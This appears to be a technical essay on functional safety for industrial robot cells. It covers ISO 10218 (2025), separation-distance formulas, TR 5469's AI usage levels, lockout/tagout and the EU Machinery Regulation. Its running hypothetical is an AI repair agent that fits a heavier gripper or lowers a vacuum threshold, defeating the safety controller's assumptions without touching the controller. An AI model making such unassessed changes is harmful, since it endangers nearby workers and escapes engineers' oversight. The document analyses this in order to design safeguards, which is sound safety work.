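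These rates describe random hardware failures, such as a relay contact that welds shut. Mistakes in design or configuration are *systematic failures*. They have a definite cause, recur in the same circumstances, and go away only when someone changes the design, the procedure or the documents. The standards require careful development and review to prevent them, but the hourly rate does not include them. For example, a protective stop with a 2.0 m field may comfortably reach PL d, which means it will almost always work when someone enters the field, even if 2.0 m is not far enough to keep that person safe.

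### What the 2025 edition changed

Matthias Umbreit, who sits on the international robotics committee, describes the revision of ISO 10218 in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The previous edition, from 2011, generally required PL d for every safety-related control function, with a structure in which no single fault can disable the function. The new Part 2 instead lists nearly every conceivable safety function of a robot cell and gives each a default level. The protective stop and reduced speed, which must be no more than 250 mm/s, are both at PL d. The emergency stop needs only PL c, presumably because it is a backup that works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button. A designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment, but this requires more paperwork.

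Part 1 now has two classes of robot. Class I is for arms too weak to pose a significant hazard, which must pass a force test and usually need only PL b. Class II covers all other industrial robots, which are the vast majority. A robot that moves 12 kg cartons at 1.5 m/s would be in Class II.

The revision also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that work near people, and drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains in the introduction that engineers can develop and validate only an *application* as collaborative. Safety depends on the combination of arm, tool, load and surroundings, so fitting a different gripper to the same arm creates, in principle, a new combination to assess.

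Several other requirements bear on that swap. Part 1 has clauses on setting the payload, setting the parameters of safety functions, and limiting the robot's stopping time and distance, with a mandatory annex on measuring both. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* covers minimum separation distances at the level of the cell. The 2025 edition also makes lifting capability an explicit requirement, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The 2011 edition stated no safety factor for lifting or for moving a load dynamically, although robot makers seem to have managed without one, since an arm has to hold its load to be useful.

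Artificial intelligence does not appear in ISO's list of the main changes to Part 1, in Part 1's clause titles, or in Umbreit's account of the revision. The requirements on payload and stopping time still apply whether a technician, a script or a language model changes the machine. But the edition gives an integrator little help with a robot that changes its own gripper when nobody is there to repeat the measurements.

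In its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asks the European standards bodies for robot standards that include provisions for safety functions governed by machine learning. The first deadline was 20 January 2026, with follow-up work due by 2034. The robot entry would cover a neural network that replaces the scanner. The carton cell's repair system is outside the safety functions, so it would fall, if anywhere, under a broader entry for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". The request supports the EU's new Machinery Regulation, but the Commission formally recognised the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 under the older Machinery Directive, in September 2026.

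### How large a protective field must be

A scanner that triggers a stop is useful only if the arm can stop before the person reaches it. *Speed and separation monitoring* is the technique of slowing or stopping a robot according to how close people are, and ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the smallest safe distance:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are distances that the person and the arm cover before the arm comes to rest.

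- **S_h** is how far the person walks. It equals v_h (T_r + T_s), where v_h is walking speed, T_r the system's reaction time and T_s the time the arm takes to brake.
- **S_r** is how far the arm travels before the brakes act, v_r T_r, where v_r is the arm's speed towards the person.
- **S_s** is how far the arm travels while braking. If the deceleration is constant, the arm's average speed during the stop is half its initial speed, and S_s = v_r T_s / 2.
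- **C** is how far a person can reach into the field before the scanner detects them. A scanner near the floor detects legs, and an outstretched hand may be most of a metre ahead of them.
- **Z_d** and **Z_r** allow for errors in measuring the position of the person and the robot.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which the person and the arm move straight toward each other. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, use the same calculation with a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the value in ISO 13855. The reaction time in their calculation includes the scanner's response time, one PLC cycle and the time the brakes take to engage.

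The required separation distance depends heavily on how fast people are assumed to approach. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) works through the terms for a small arm moving at 0.3 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.08 s and a stopping time of 0.15 s. Because the workspace is small, it uses an approach speed of 0.8 m/s for people. Assuming constant deceleration, these values give a distance of about 0.35 m. If people approached at 1.6 m/s, the same arm would need about 0.53 m.

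### The heavier gripper

One of the six fixes for the low-vacuum fault is to fit the heavier spare gripper. This would probably restore the vacuum and let the line restart. Suppose the cell's protective field extends 2.0 m, the reaction time is 0.1 s, and the reach and measurement terms (C, Z_d and Z_r) total 0.95 m. The arm stops from 1.5 m/s in 0.30 s with the original gripper, but needs 0.45 s with the heavier one because the same brakes have more mass to stop. These figures are illustrative.

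| Part of the required distance | Original gripper | Heavier gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking at 1.6 m/s (S_h) | 0.64 m | 0.88 m |
| Arm before the brakes act (S_r) | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Arm while braking (S_s) | 0.23 m | 0.34 m |
| Reach and measurement error (C + Z_d + Z_r) | 0.95 m | 0.95 m |
| **Total** | **1.97 m** | **2.32 m** |

The 2.0 m field was long enough before the swap but is 0.32 m too short after it. About two thirds of the increase in required distance comes from the person walking for an extra 0.15 s.

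(A stop of 0.30 s from 1.5 m/s averages 5 m/s². The 10 m/s² that shook the carton loose in the earlier example would be the peak of such a stop, if the deceleration rises and falls evenly.)

In the worst case, the arm is still moving at about 0.56 m/s when it hits the person's outstretched hand. That is more than twice the standard's limit for reduced speed, and the arm is carrying a carton and a heavier tool. Yet every component of the safety function has worked. The scanner detected the person at 2.0 m, the safety controller responded within 0.1 s, and the brakes applied their full force.

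A much smaller increase in stopping time than 50% would make the 2.0 m field too short. Each additional 0.01 s adds 2.35 cm to the required distance, and the field has only 3.5 cm to spare, so a stopping time of 0.315 s uses up the margin. If braking force stays constant, 5% more moving mass is enough to cause that increase. A 50% increase would be a lot to attribute to a gripper, since the brakes also have to stop the arm and the carton.

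By the same arithmetic, the integrator could extend the field to 2.32 m, or keep it at 2.0 m and slow the arm to about 1.17 m/s, 22% below its normal speed. Braking harder could also work in principle, but Bajrami and colleagues point out that for heavy loads the drive train, the fixture and the workpiece limit how hard a robot can brake. With suction cups the limit may be lower, because a harder stop can also make a carton slide off. Either of the first two remedies would be simple if somebody knew that the swap required it. Nothing in particular would prompt a repair system that finds the spare gripper in a maintenance record to run this calculation, and, as with the lowered vacuum threshold, normal production would not reveal the error.

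### Is AI harmless outside the safety controller?

People who build such systems often say that AI can do no harm as long as it stays out of the safety controller. Even if the AI chooses a bad position or writes a poor program, they argue, a separate, validated system will stop the arm if anyone comes near.

Keeping the safety system separate from the language model prevents the model's mistakes from disabling the scanner, and the protective stop works regardless of why the arm was moving. Bajrami and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research institute in Stuttgart relied on this separation when they put cameras in two working robot cells to record where people walk. Their software recommends a better size for the protective field, but it has no connection to the safety system. A safety engineer reviews each recommendation and updates the risk assessment before anything changes. An error in the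 cameras' analysis can therefore spoil the recommendation without making the cell less safe. The companies would not have allowed the installation without this arrangement.

The heavier gripper shows where the claim fails. The swap leaves the safety controller's program, settings and wiring unchanged, so a checksum of its configuration would still match the one taken at acceptance. But the controller's field size is right only for an arm that stops in 0.30 s, and with the heavier gripper the arm takes longer. The AI defeated the safety controller without accessing it, by changing the stopping time on which its settings are based.

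Walking robots have an extreme form of this problem. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a cell with a light curtain and a safety PLC, built from components and methods suitable for PL e and SIL 3, but does not claim that rating for the whole system. The humanoid's stopping time depends on where it is in its stride and on the software policy that keeps it balanced. Neither is certified, and better safety electronics would not remove the dependence. The separation distance is therefore only a bound based on the slowest stops the researchers measured. A humanoid may also walk towards the curtain, so they had to restrict its route and speed.

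Defenders of the claim can reasonably answer that the assumptions can be held constant too. If a physical barrier keeps people away from the robot, and hard limits on speed and payload keep the arm within the range the integrator assessed, no repair can invalidate the calculation. This works, but only under conditions that are easy to get wrong.

A fence is the simplest case, but the protection it gives depends on how its gate works. If opening the gate only triggers a stop, a person can walk through while the arm is still braking, so the gate's required distance from the arm depends on the stopping time, as the scanner's field does. If the gate stays locked until the arm is at rest, the stopping time no longer affects whether the arm can strike someone who enters, and a heavier gripper would only make people wait slightly longer. A locked gate doesn't help with the carton cell, which opens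 onto an aisle.

Limits work only if they cover every quantity in the calculation that a fix could change. A speed limit alone would not catch the heavier gripper, because the arm never exceeds 1.5 m/s. A payload limit would, provided that it counts the gripper as well as the carton and that something physically prevents or reliably detects an excess. Keeping heavier grippers off the tool rack would be enough to prevent one.

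The cell could instead limit the stopping time directly. ISO 10218-1 includes this as a safety function, which requires the robot to keep its movement within what it can stop in a set time. With the limit at 0.30 s and the weaker deceleration of the heavier gripper, the arm would slow to about 1.0 m/s, and the 2.0 m field would be sufficient again. However, if the controller calculates its stopping time from a payload setting, an incorrect setting makes the calculation wrong. The language models in *FactoryBench* rarely identified a wrong setting of this kind. Where a stopping-time limit depends on the payload, the payload setting is part of the safety function even if it looks like a tuning parameter, and a repair system must not be able to change it freely.

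The integrator can also size the field for the worst permitted case from the start. Measuring the stopping time with the heaviest gripper on the rack gives a field radius of 2.32 m, and the robot may then swap freely between the grippers there. But a circular field of that radius covers 39% more floor than one of 1.97 m, so it takes in more of the aisle and more passers-by stop the arm.

Factories have an incentive to cut spare safety distance. Bajrami and colleagues showed that the safety distance in one of their cells could fall from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, about 17%, while still satisfying the formula. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. Two cells are very little evidence, but they show why a factory might see spare distance as waste, even though a later gripper change could make it necessary. The two companies were still reluctant to change a safety concept that had already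 passed acceptance testing, because any change requires a new risk assessment, and a factory reluctant to do one reassessment will not want to do one after every repair.

Controlling speed, payload and distance protects only against the hazards that those limits address. Lowering the vacuum threshold changes none of the three, and a protective stop can still throw a carton into the aisle.

Listing what each safety function assumes is a more useful rule than keeping AI out of one particular computer. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and governance for AI-driven machines, proposes linking every hazard to its detection requirement, distance calculation, stop function, measured worst-case reaction and stopping times, and a named person responsible. When an independent system protects against a hazard, engineers mainly need to validate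 it again if the system itself, its sensor coverage, its timing assumptions or the operating conditions change. Under this rule, replacing a worn suction cup with an identical one would probably not require new measurements, but fitting the heavier gripper would, because it changes the stopping time. The rule depends on a complete list, so someone must have recorded that the field size assumes 0.30 s.

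### How the standards classify AI near a safety function

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into six usage levels by how closely they relate to a safety function. The carton-cell examples here are illustrations and do not come from TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the carton cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A neural network that detects people in place of the scanner |
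| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network that diagnoses a dirty scanner lens |
| B1 | A tool for developing the safety system, where the resulting function can decide automatically | A language model that writes code for the safety controller |
| B2 | A tool for developing the safety system, with no automated decisions | A language model that drafts test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A repair system that can change the gripper |
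| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation and control to have no effect on it | A system that only rearranges cartons on the pallet, within fixed limits |

A second scale classifies the AI technology. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards, such as a simple model whose parameters they set by hand. Class II is AI that needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. Class III is AI for which no known methods would reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep-learning models will probably fall into Class II or III. A large language model that composes repairs from retrieved text seems closer to Class III.

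The report lists no suitable set of requirements for Class III technology at any level from A1 to C, because none was known when it appeared in 2024. At level D, existing safety concepts apply to all three classes. Level D is also the only level where the AI may keep learning in service. For a manufacturer whose repair system uses a language model, safety assurance therefore depends almost entirely on whether the system is at level C or level D.

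The heavier gripper puts the carton cell's repair system at level C. The report's examples of separation at level D are sandboxes and hypervisors, which isolate one program from another, much as Rockwell Automation isolates the agent that writes its PLC code. A sandbox can keep the repair system from altering the safety controller's memory, but it can't keep a heavier load on the arm from affecting the brakes. Level D also requires "behaviour control", which is harder to achieve than separation for a robot. It would have to include a limit on what the arm may pick up, perhaps enforced by a runtime monitor.

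The scheme is also awkward for self-repairing robots because it classifies an AI by its place in the system, and a repair agent doesn't have a fixed place. If the carton cell's agent swaps a suction cup for an identical one, it might count as level D. If it fits the heavier gripper, it is at level C. If it shrinks the protective field, it is configuring the safety function itself, which resembles development at level B1 except that the line is running. To classify the agent accurately, an assessor would have to use the most demanding level that any available fix could reach, or restrict the agent to a list of fixes that all belong at level D.

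The rule on learning has a similar gap. A language model that retrieves documents need not learn in the ordinary sense, since its internal parameters can stay fixed. But adding a repair record to the document store may change how the model behaves later. The report's concern about behaviour that moves steadily away from what engineers tested therefore applies here too, although the footnote on learning may not.

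The report does cover a case close to the gripper problem, in which a model works out how close an operator may safely come. If someone increases the machine's speed and the model does not account for it, its answers become wrong even though its inputs look the same. In that example, the AI is part of the safety function and an engineer changes the machine. The carton cell also ends up with an outdated safe distance, but there the AI changes the machine and is outside the safety function.

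IEC 61508 is stricter. Its software part lists dynamic reconfiguration and fault correction by artificial intelligence as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, and SIL 2 is the default for a protective stop. This applies to software within the safety system, so it rules out very little of what a repair agent would do to the rest of the cell.

TR 5469 is guidance and contains no requirements that a factory could comply with. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should supply them. The proposal, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, says that existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems and that industries find the technology hard to adopt as a result. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, which lists Part 1 as a project begun in February 2025, says the document will cover AI within safety functions, AI as a tool for developing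 and verifying them, and conventional safety functions that keep an AI-controlled system safe. The carton cell is an example of the last. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain examples of application and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. For now, an integrator who wants to claim level D for a robot that can change its own gripper has to build the argument from the older standards, starting with a new measurement of the stopping time.

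## Repairing a machine that is still running

A fix can endanger people while it is under way as well as afterwards. The machine may be half dismantled, or in a position its ordinary program never uses. Maintenance workers normally stop the machine and make sure it can't start again until they have finished. A robot that changes its own suction cup can't do the same, because it needs power to make the repair.

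### Why maintenance starts with a stop

A machine that has stopped moving can still hold enough energy to injure someone. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's technical manual *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* lists capacitors, springs and pressurized cylinders among the places where energy can remain in a robot. The pneumatic tools on robot arms typically run on air at 80 to 90 psi, or about 6 bar. Suppose compressed air drives the carton cell's vacuum pump and also blows cartons off the suction cups. Air trapped at full line pressure behind one 20 cm² cup could push on it with up to 1,200 newtons, ten times the weight of a carton.

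A raised load also stores energy. A 12 kg carton held 1.5 metres above the floor has about 177 joules of potential energy, thirteen times its kinetic energy when the arm moves it at full speed. If a technician releases a joint brake without supporting the arm, the arm will sag or fall.

The other danger is unexpected start-up, because a robot waiting for a signal looks the same as one that is switched off. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The robot had been still only because the reflector was dirty. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled that the way was clear, and the robot started moving again and hit the worker.

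### Lockout and tagout

In the United States, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the regulation numbered 1910.147, sets out how workers must isolate a machine before servicing it. For a technician changing a suction cup by hand, the sequence would be roughly this:

1. Find out what kinds of energy the cell contains, how much, and how to control them.
2. Shut the cell down in an orderly way.
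3. Open the main electrical disconnect and close the air valve.
4. Put a personal lock on each of them.
5. Vent the remaining air, lower or support the arm, and let the capacitors discharge.
6. Verify that the cell is dead, for example by trying to start it.

Afterwards, the technician clears away the tools, checks that everyone is out of the machine, removes the locks and tells the people who work there that the locks are off. *Tagout* replaces the lock with a warning tag, mainly where a device has no place for a lock. It is weaker because a tag doesn't physically hold anything.

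A lockout lock belongs to one person, and normally only that person may remove it, which protects workers from each other's mistakes. OSHRC, the US commission that reviews disputed workplace-safety citations, describes a death at the manufacturer Ajin, where everyone entering a robot cell was supposed to hang a personal lock on the open gate to keep the equipment inside from starting. Several people, including two supervisors, went in, and nobody hung a lock. A robot started up and crushed one of the people inside against another machine.

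The regulation also defines an energy isolating device as one that physically prevents the flow of energy, such as a circuit breaker or a line valve. Push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices don't qualify. A repair agent that sends a command to disable the gripper has not isolated it under this definition, however reliable the command is, because another command could undo it.

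Minor tool changes, adjustments and similar servicing during production need no lockout if they are routine, repetitive and integral to using the equipment for production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. BHHC Safety Center's *When does the lockout tagout standard apply* gives remote oilers and specially designed servicing tools as examples of these measures. Pulling a torn label out of the carton cell with a long hook, several times a shift, might meet all of these conditions. Reaching in by hand because the job takes only ten seconds would not, since being quick does not protect the worker. OSHA (1999) states that, outside this exception, no employee may ever put any part of the body into a hazardous area while the machine is running or energized.

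### When the repairer is a robot

Regulation 1910.147 covers servicing in which unexpected start-up or stored energy could injure employees. If the carton robot changes its own cup while nobody can reach it, no employee is exposed to that danger. On a plain reading, the robot doesn't have to lock itself out. This seems right, because the rule exists to prevent injuries to people and doesn't cover damage to the robot itself.

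Lockout also informs people who aren't making the repair. The lock shows anyone passing that the cell is out of service, and the regulation requires notice to employees who operate the machine or work in the area, both before the locks go on and after they come off. When a robot makes the repair, there is no lock and probably no duty to give this notice. Someone in the aisle who sees a stationary arm may reasonably conclude that it has broken down. Guards and the scanner still protect that person, but the factory would need to replace the lock as a visible sign with a light or display that shows a repair is in progress.

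When a technician comes to help and starts servicing the machine, the ordinary rule applies in full, including isolation, a personal lock and verification. The lock works as well against a language model as against a careless coworker, since neither can close a disconnect that someone has padlocked open. The technician is at risk after arriving but before applying the lock. If the agent tries another procedure in that time, the arm may move with the technician beside it. The robot should therefore lose permission to move as soon as it calls for help, until a person outside the cell restores it.

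### Ways of stopping

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

| Stop category | How the arm comes to rest | Power to the drives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately, and the brakes stop the arm | Off |
| 1 | The drives slow the arm under control, and then the power goes off | Off |
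| 2 | The drives slow the arm under control | On |

Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from a maker of robot arms, explains that in a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. The more abrupt stop isn't always safer. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* notes that inertia keeps a heavy machine moving after a sudden loss of power, which can cause injuries or make them worse.

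Sources differ on category 2 stops. *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules them out for stopping a machine when there is danger. OSHA, however, describes a category 2 stop that holds a robot still while a person is in its space and lets it resume automatically once the person has left. Monitoring probably explains the difference. In OSHA's version, sensors keep checking for people, and any movement of the arm triggers an immediate stop. Without that monitoring, a single wrong command could set the arm moving.

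On ABB's robots, a protective stop and an emergency stop can each be category 0 or 1, according to ABB's *Safety manual for robot*. They differ in their trigger, which is normally a sensor for a protective stop and a person's hand for an emergency stop, and in how the machine recovers. ABB's *What is a safety stop?* explains that a protective stop disconnects only the motors and has no recovery procedure, so restoring motor power is enough. This is convenient in production, but it means that the stop itself does nothing to prevent software from resuming operation.

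There are also two ways to repair a robot without stopping it completely. In one, *manual reduced-speed mode*, a technician works near a powered arm that moves no faster than 250 mm/s, and only while the technician holds a three-position switch in its middle position. The arm stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard in fright. At 250 mm/s, the arm has one thirty-sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 1.5 m/s. For Class II robots, which include the carton robot, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires safety-rated monitoring of the speed in this mode, according to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*.

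*Degraded operation* means continuing production with reduced capability after a fault. Suppose the carton gripper has a valve for each cup and can shut off the leaking one. The remaining three cups, at 50 kPa, hold with 300 newtons instead of 400. In the simple friction model used earlier for the vacuum threshold, a 12 kg carton would then slide at 7.6 m/s², and a protective stop peaks at 10 m/s². Cartons up to about 10 kg would stay on, so the cell could keep packing those safely if their weights are known and the three cups hold the load evenly. They may not, because the grip is now off-center and the carton can tilt. An integrator can work out such a mode in advance, but a mode that a repair agent invents during a fault is supported only by the agent's own reasoning.

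### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping the arm is the usual way to make a robot cell safe, but other equipment in the cell may need to keep running. If someone cuts all the power while the arm is carrying a carton, the vacuum pump stops too. Undamaged suction cups with a check valve might hold the carton for minutes, but a leaking cup will drop it sooner. If the leak is the reason for the stop, it also shortens the time the stop remains safe. The carton cell's low-vacuum fault is easier to handle because the arm stops before lifting.

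The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires that a piece the machine is holding must not fall when the power fails. It also allows certain circuits to stay connected during maintenance, for example to hold parts, if the designer takes special steps to protect operators. Fully isolating the machine from its power can leave the load unsecured, so the usual remedy is to put the load down first. The 2025 robot standards include a *normal stop* for ordinary use, which IBF Solutions says stops the robot without unintentionally releasing the load. This stop should also discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

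Processes that involve heat are harder to stop safely. A robot that tends a furnace may stop with a part still inside, and a heated sealing bar that stops against cardboard can start a fire. A chemical reaction that gives off heat must still be cooled after the feed stops. Reaching a safe state in these processes takes a sequence of actions, such as withdrawing the part, lifting the bar or flushing the tank, and the equipment that performs them must stay powered.

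Stopping one machine can also create a hazard if a neighboring machine keeps running. If the carton arm stops but the conveyor doesn't, 12 kg cartons pile up and eventually fall into the aisle. The European Union regulation therefore requires that, where machines work together, the stop controls can also stop related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. It also allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, so that an arm that has pinned someone against a post can move away instead of holding them there.

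### What the accident records show

Records from two countries suggest that a large share of serious robot accidents happen during maintenance or while someone is clearing a fault. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths over 26 years. Layne found them by searching the written descriptions in a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", then reading each match to confirm that a robot was involved. Of the 41 deaths, 24 (59%) involved maintenance. The descriptions gave the kind of work for 17 of those 24, and in 12 of the 17 it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

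Maintenance appeared in 42% of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 73% of the 22 deaths from 2005 on. These totals are small, and part of the rise may be due to better reporting, because census staff had much more room for descriptions from 2011.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) classified 369 accidents reported in Korea between 2009 and 2019, including injuries as well as deaths. Maintenance accounted for 43%, and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but the paper links these to abnormal jobs, such as removing foreign matter without stopping the robot properly or dealing with an emergency when it suddenly moved. Counting only the accidents labeled "maintenance" would therefore miss many that happened while someone was fixing a problem.

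The largest collection, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), is less informative on this point. It covers 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. Claims fell by 51% over the period, though the study doesn't relate them to the number of robots in use. The robot had power in 49% of the cases and no power in 19%. In the remaining 33%, the one to three sentences in the file didn't make clear whether it had power. The total also includes back strains from lifting parts, which lockout would not prevent. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), an analysis of 77 accidents in US severe-injury reports, also calls for more detailed and structured descriptions.

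None of these studies compares the danger of an hour of maintenance with that of an hour of production. Fences keep people away from most robots while they run, so a high share of accidents happening during maintenance is partly a sign that the fences work. Other machines also injure people during maintenance. The U.S. Department of Labor cited a commercial bakery after a worker broke an arm clearing dough from a machine in September 2025, and one of the violations was failing to lock out a machine during servicing.

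The evidence makes a fair case for letting robots do this work, because workers who stay out of the cell can't be crushed in it. If robots had done the unjamming, sensor cleaning and troubleshooting in Layne's 12 cases, up to 29% of the 41 deaths might have been avoided. This figure is rough because it assumes the robots would have succeeded every time without creating dangers of their own, and it leaves out the seven maintenance deaths with no description of the work.

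In the same records, the cause of death or injury was often a restart. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a December 2024 case in which an 18-year-old was cleaning a sensor inside a robot enclosure. Sensors at the entrance had stopped the robot when he went in, but a coworker who didn't know he was there reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him. A robot that clears its own faults would perform that reset itself, many times a week. The studies describe people repairing robots, so they provide no evidence of how well a robot would do this. Future records may not help much either, because if a robot struck a passer-by while changing its own suction cup, an investigator could easily file the accident under normal operation.

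### Changing the suction cup

Of the six proposed fixes, replacing a worn cup with a new one of the same type probably has the least harmful result. Almost all the risk is in doing the work. The Machinery Regulation requires maintenance points to be outside danger zones, or other measures that make the work safe. Suppose the integrator has put a tool station at the back of the cell, away from the aisle. A careful version of the fix could then go as follows.

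The arm is already empty. To clear the cell, the line controller stops the conveyor into it and sends the cartons to the cell next door, whose arm keeps the line going at a lower rate.

The arm moves to the station at 250 mm/s with the scanner active. The safety controller should enforce this speed limit so that an error in the repair program can't override it. Some arms already allow this. For example, Universal Robots describes robots with separate "normal" and "reduced" sets of safety limits, and a safety input selects between them.

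A valve shuts off the gripper's air supply and vents the air left in the line. A separate pressure sensor confirms that the line is empty. The arm still has electrical power, so this isolates one energy source but is not lockout.

To change the cup on the gripper, a fork strips off the old one and the arm presses the gripper onto a new one. A holder that accepts only one type of cup prevents the robot from fitting the wrong one, which is more dependable than having software read the part number.

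To test the repair, the robot draws a vacuum against a flat plate with its gripper once the air is back on. The vacuum must reach 50 kPa and hold. The arm then lifts a 12 kg test weight a few centimeters above the station and brakes as hard as it would in a protective stop, which normal production would not test.

**Restarting.** The cell shows a warning light, sounds a signal, checks that the field is empty, and resumes.

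Several of these steps could surprise a person. The arm travels to the station along a path that people working nearby may never have seen, and OSHA warns that infrequent movements in a complex program can be unexpected. The arm then stands still for a while and looks shut down, until the air returns with a hiss and the arm makes an abrupt test stop. A technician who saw the fault code may already be walking over with a replacement cup.

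If the neighboring arm reaches across to take cartons from the first cell's conveyor, the two robots' working areas overlap, and OSHA notes that one robot can hit a worker who is servicing another. Locking out the first arm would not stop the second, so a technician who came to free a stuck cup would have to lock out both. It is simpler to divert the cartons and keep each arm in its own cell.

### Restarting and working with a guard open

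The European Union regulation covers both situations in Annex III, its list of essential safety requirements. Under section 1.2.3, a machine may generally start, restart after any stoppage, or significantly change its operating conditions only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. A machine in automatic mode, however, may do all of these without human intervention, provided that this does not lead to a hazardous situation.

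The carton robot may restart itself after changing a cup only if nobody is within reach, and the designer has to show that this condition is met. This is difficult because a sensor at an entrance detects someone going in but can't confirm that the person has come out. A scanner near the floor covers an area continuously, but it can miss someone kneeling on the conveyor frame or standing behind a pallet. The repair must also have worked, since a cell that restarts with a badly seated cup may throw a carton. If a person pressed the emergency stop, releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one.

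Section 1.2.5 covers work with a guard open or a protective device disabled. The mode selector must then do four things at the same time:

- disable all other control and operating modes;
- allow hazardous functions only through controls that someone keeps holding;
- allow them only under reduced-risk conditions, with no hazards from linked sequences;
- prevent anyone from setting off a hazardous function by acting on a sensor, deliberately or by accident.

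If a design can't meet all four together, the selector must activate other protective measures that ensure a safe zone for the work.

The last condition would have prevented the accident with the cleaned reflector. For autonomous repair, the most important requirement is the held control, which works because a frightened or injured person lets go. Software can keep a signal on indefinitely, so letting a language model "hold" the control would satisfy the wording but remove the protection. The sensible reading is that a robot can't carry out its own repair program in this mode. While the guard is open, the person at the machine controls the movement and the agent can only advise.

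### Should the robot keep going?

The best reason to let a robot repair itself is that people would enter the cell less often. The same annex of European law already requires designers to limit the need for operators to intervene. Suppose the carton cell has 20 low-vacuum faults a month and the robot clears 18 of them, so technicians go in twice instead of 20 times. Each visit would have to be ten times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. The visits probably would become more dangerous, because technicians would face the hardest faults with less practice, and the robot may leave the arm in an odd position. A tenfold increase still seems unlikely if the technicians lock the cell out every time.

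OSHA lists time pressure as a source of accidents, because workers in a hurry skip shutdown steps and fail to notice where others are standing. A robot doesn't get impatient, but the manager who decides how long its tests may take can. If a neighboring cell can take over the robot's work, there is less reason for anyone to hurry.

However, the robot makes 18 repairs a month beside an aisle with power on, and restarts the cell after each one. The comparison of technicians' visits does not include the risk from these repairs and restarts, and no accident data exist to estimate it. Keeping a machine running reduces restarts only when the fix avoids a stop, such as shutting off a leaking cup and packing lighter cartons. Changing the cup still requires a stop and a restart, and now no person looks around the cell before the robot moves.

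For this fix, it is reasonable for the robot to continue if the tool station is out of people's reach and the safety controller prevents a restart while anyone is inside, but not if a person has to help. A shared repair, in which the technician steadies the gripper while the robot presses on the cup, would put the technician's hands near a powered arm and lose the main benefit of both letting the robot work alone and stopping it. The robot should either finish the job alone or stop, put down whatever it is holding, and stay stopped until the technician has removed the last lock and restarted the cell from outside.

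## What the law says about machines that change themselves

Before anyone may use a new robot cell in the European Union, its manufacturer must show that it meets the law's safety requirements. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation sets those requirements, replacing a directive from 2006. The manufacturer carries out a risk assessment, writes technical documentation, declares that the machine conforms and attaches the CE mark. For the carton cell, the integrator is legally the manufacturer.

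The European Union's legislators knew that such an assessment might not stay true. In the recitals, the numbered reasons at the front of the law, they describe machines that can learn new actions and become more autonomous, and they note that the 2006 directive had gaps in this area. The rules meant to fill those gaps are mostly in Annex III, which also governs restarts. Some apply to every machine, and others only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", a phrase the regulation doesn't define. The rule that matters most for the carton cell applies to every machine, so the argument over that phrase doesn't affect it.

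### Hazards the manufacturer can foresee

Under Annex III's general principles, the risk assessment must include hazards that could arise later as the machine's self-evolving behaviour changes in intended ways, if the manufacturer can foresee them when the machine goes on the market. A recital extends this to software updates that the manufacturer already expects at that point.

An integrator that sells the carton cell with a repair agent intends the agent to make changes. The integrator can't assess each fix in advance, because the agent will assemble many of them from manuals and repair records that don't exist yet. But it can assess the agent's limits, such as the heaviest gripper on the rack, the highest speed and the lowest vacuum threshold. An assessment that allowed "any change the manuals recommend" would be worthless, because it would leave the hazards unidentified.

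The duty covers only what the manufacturer intended. If the factory buys a repair agent from another company two years later, the integrator did not have to include it in the assessment.

### Changes that nobody may make

Point (d) of Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules where the change could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.

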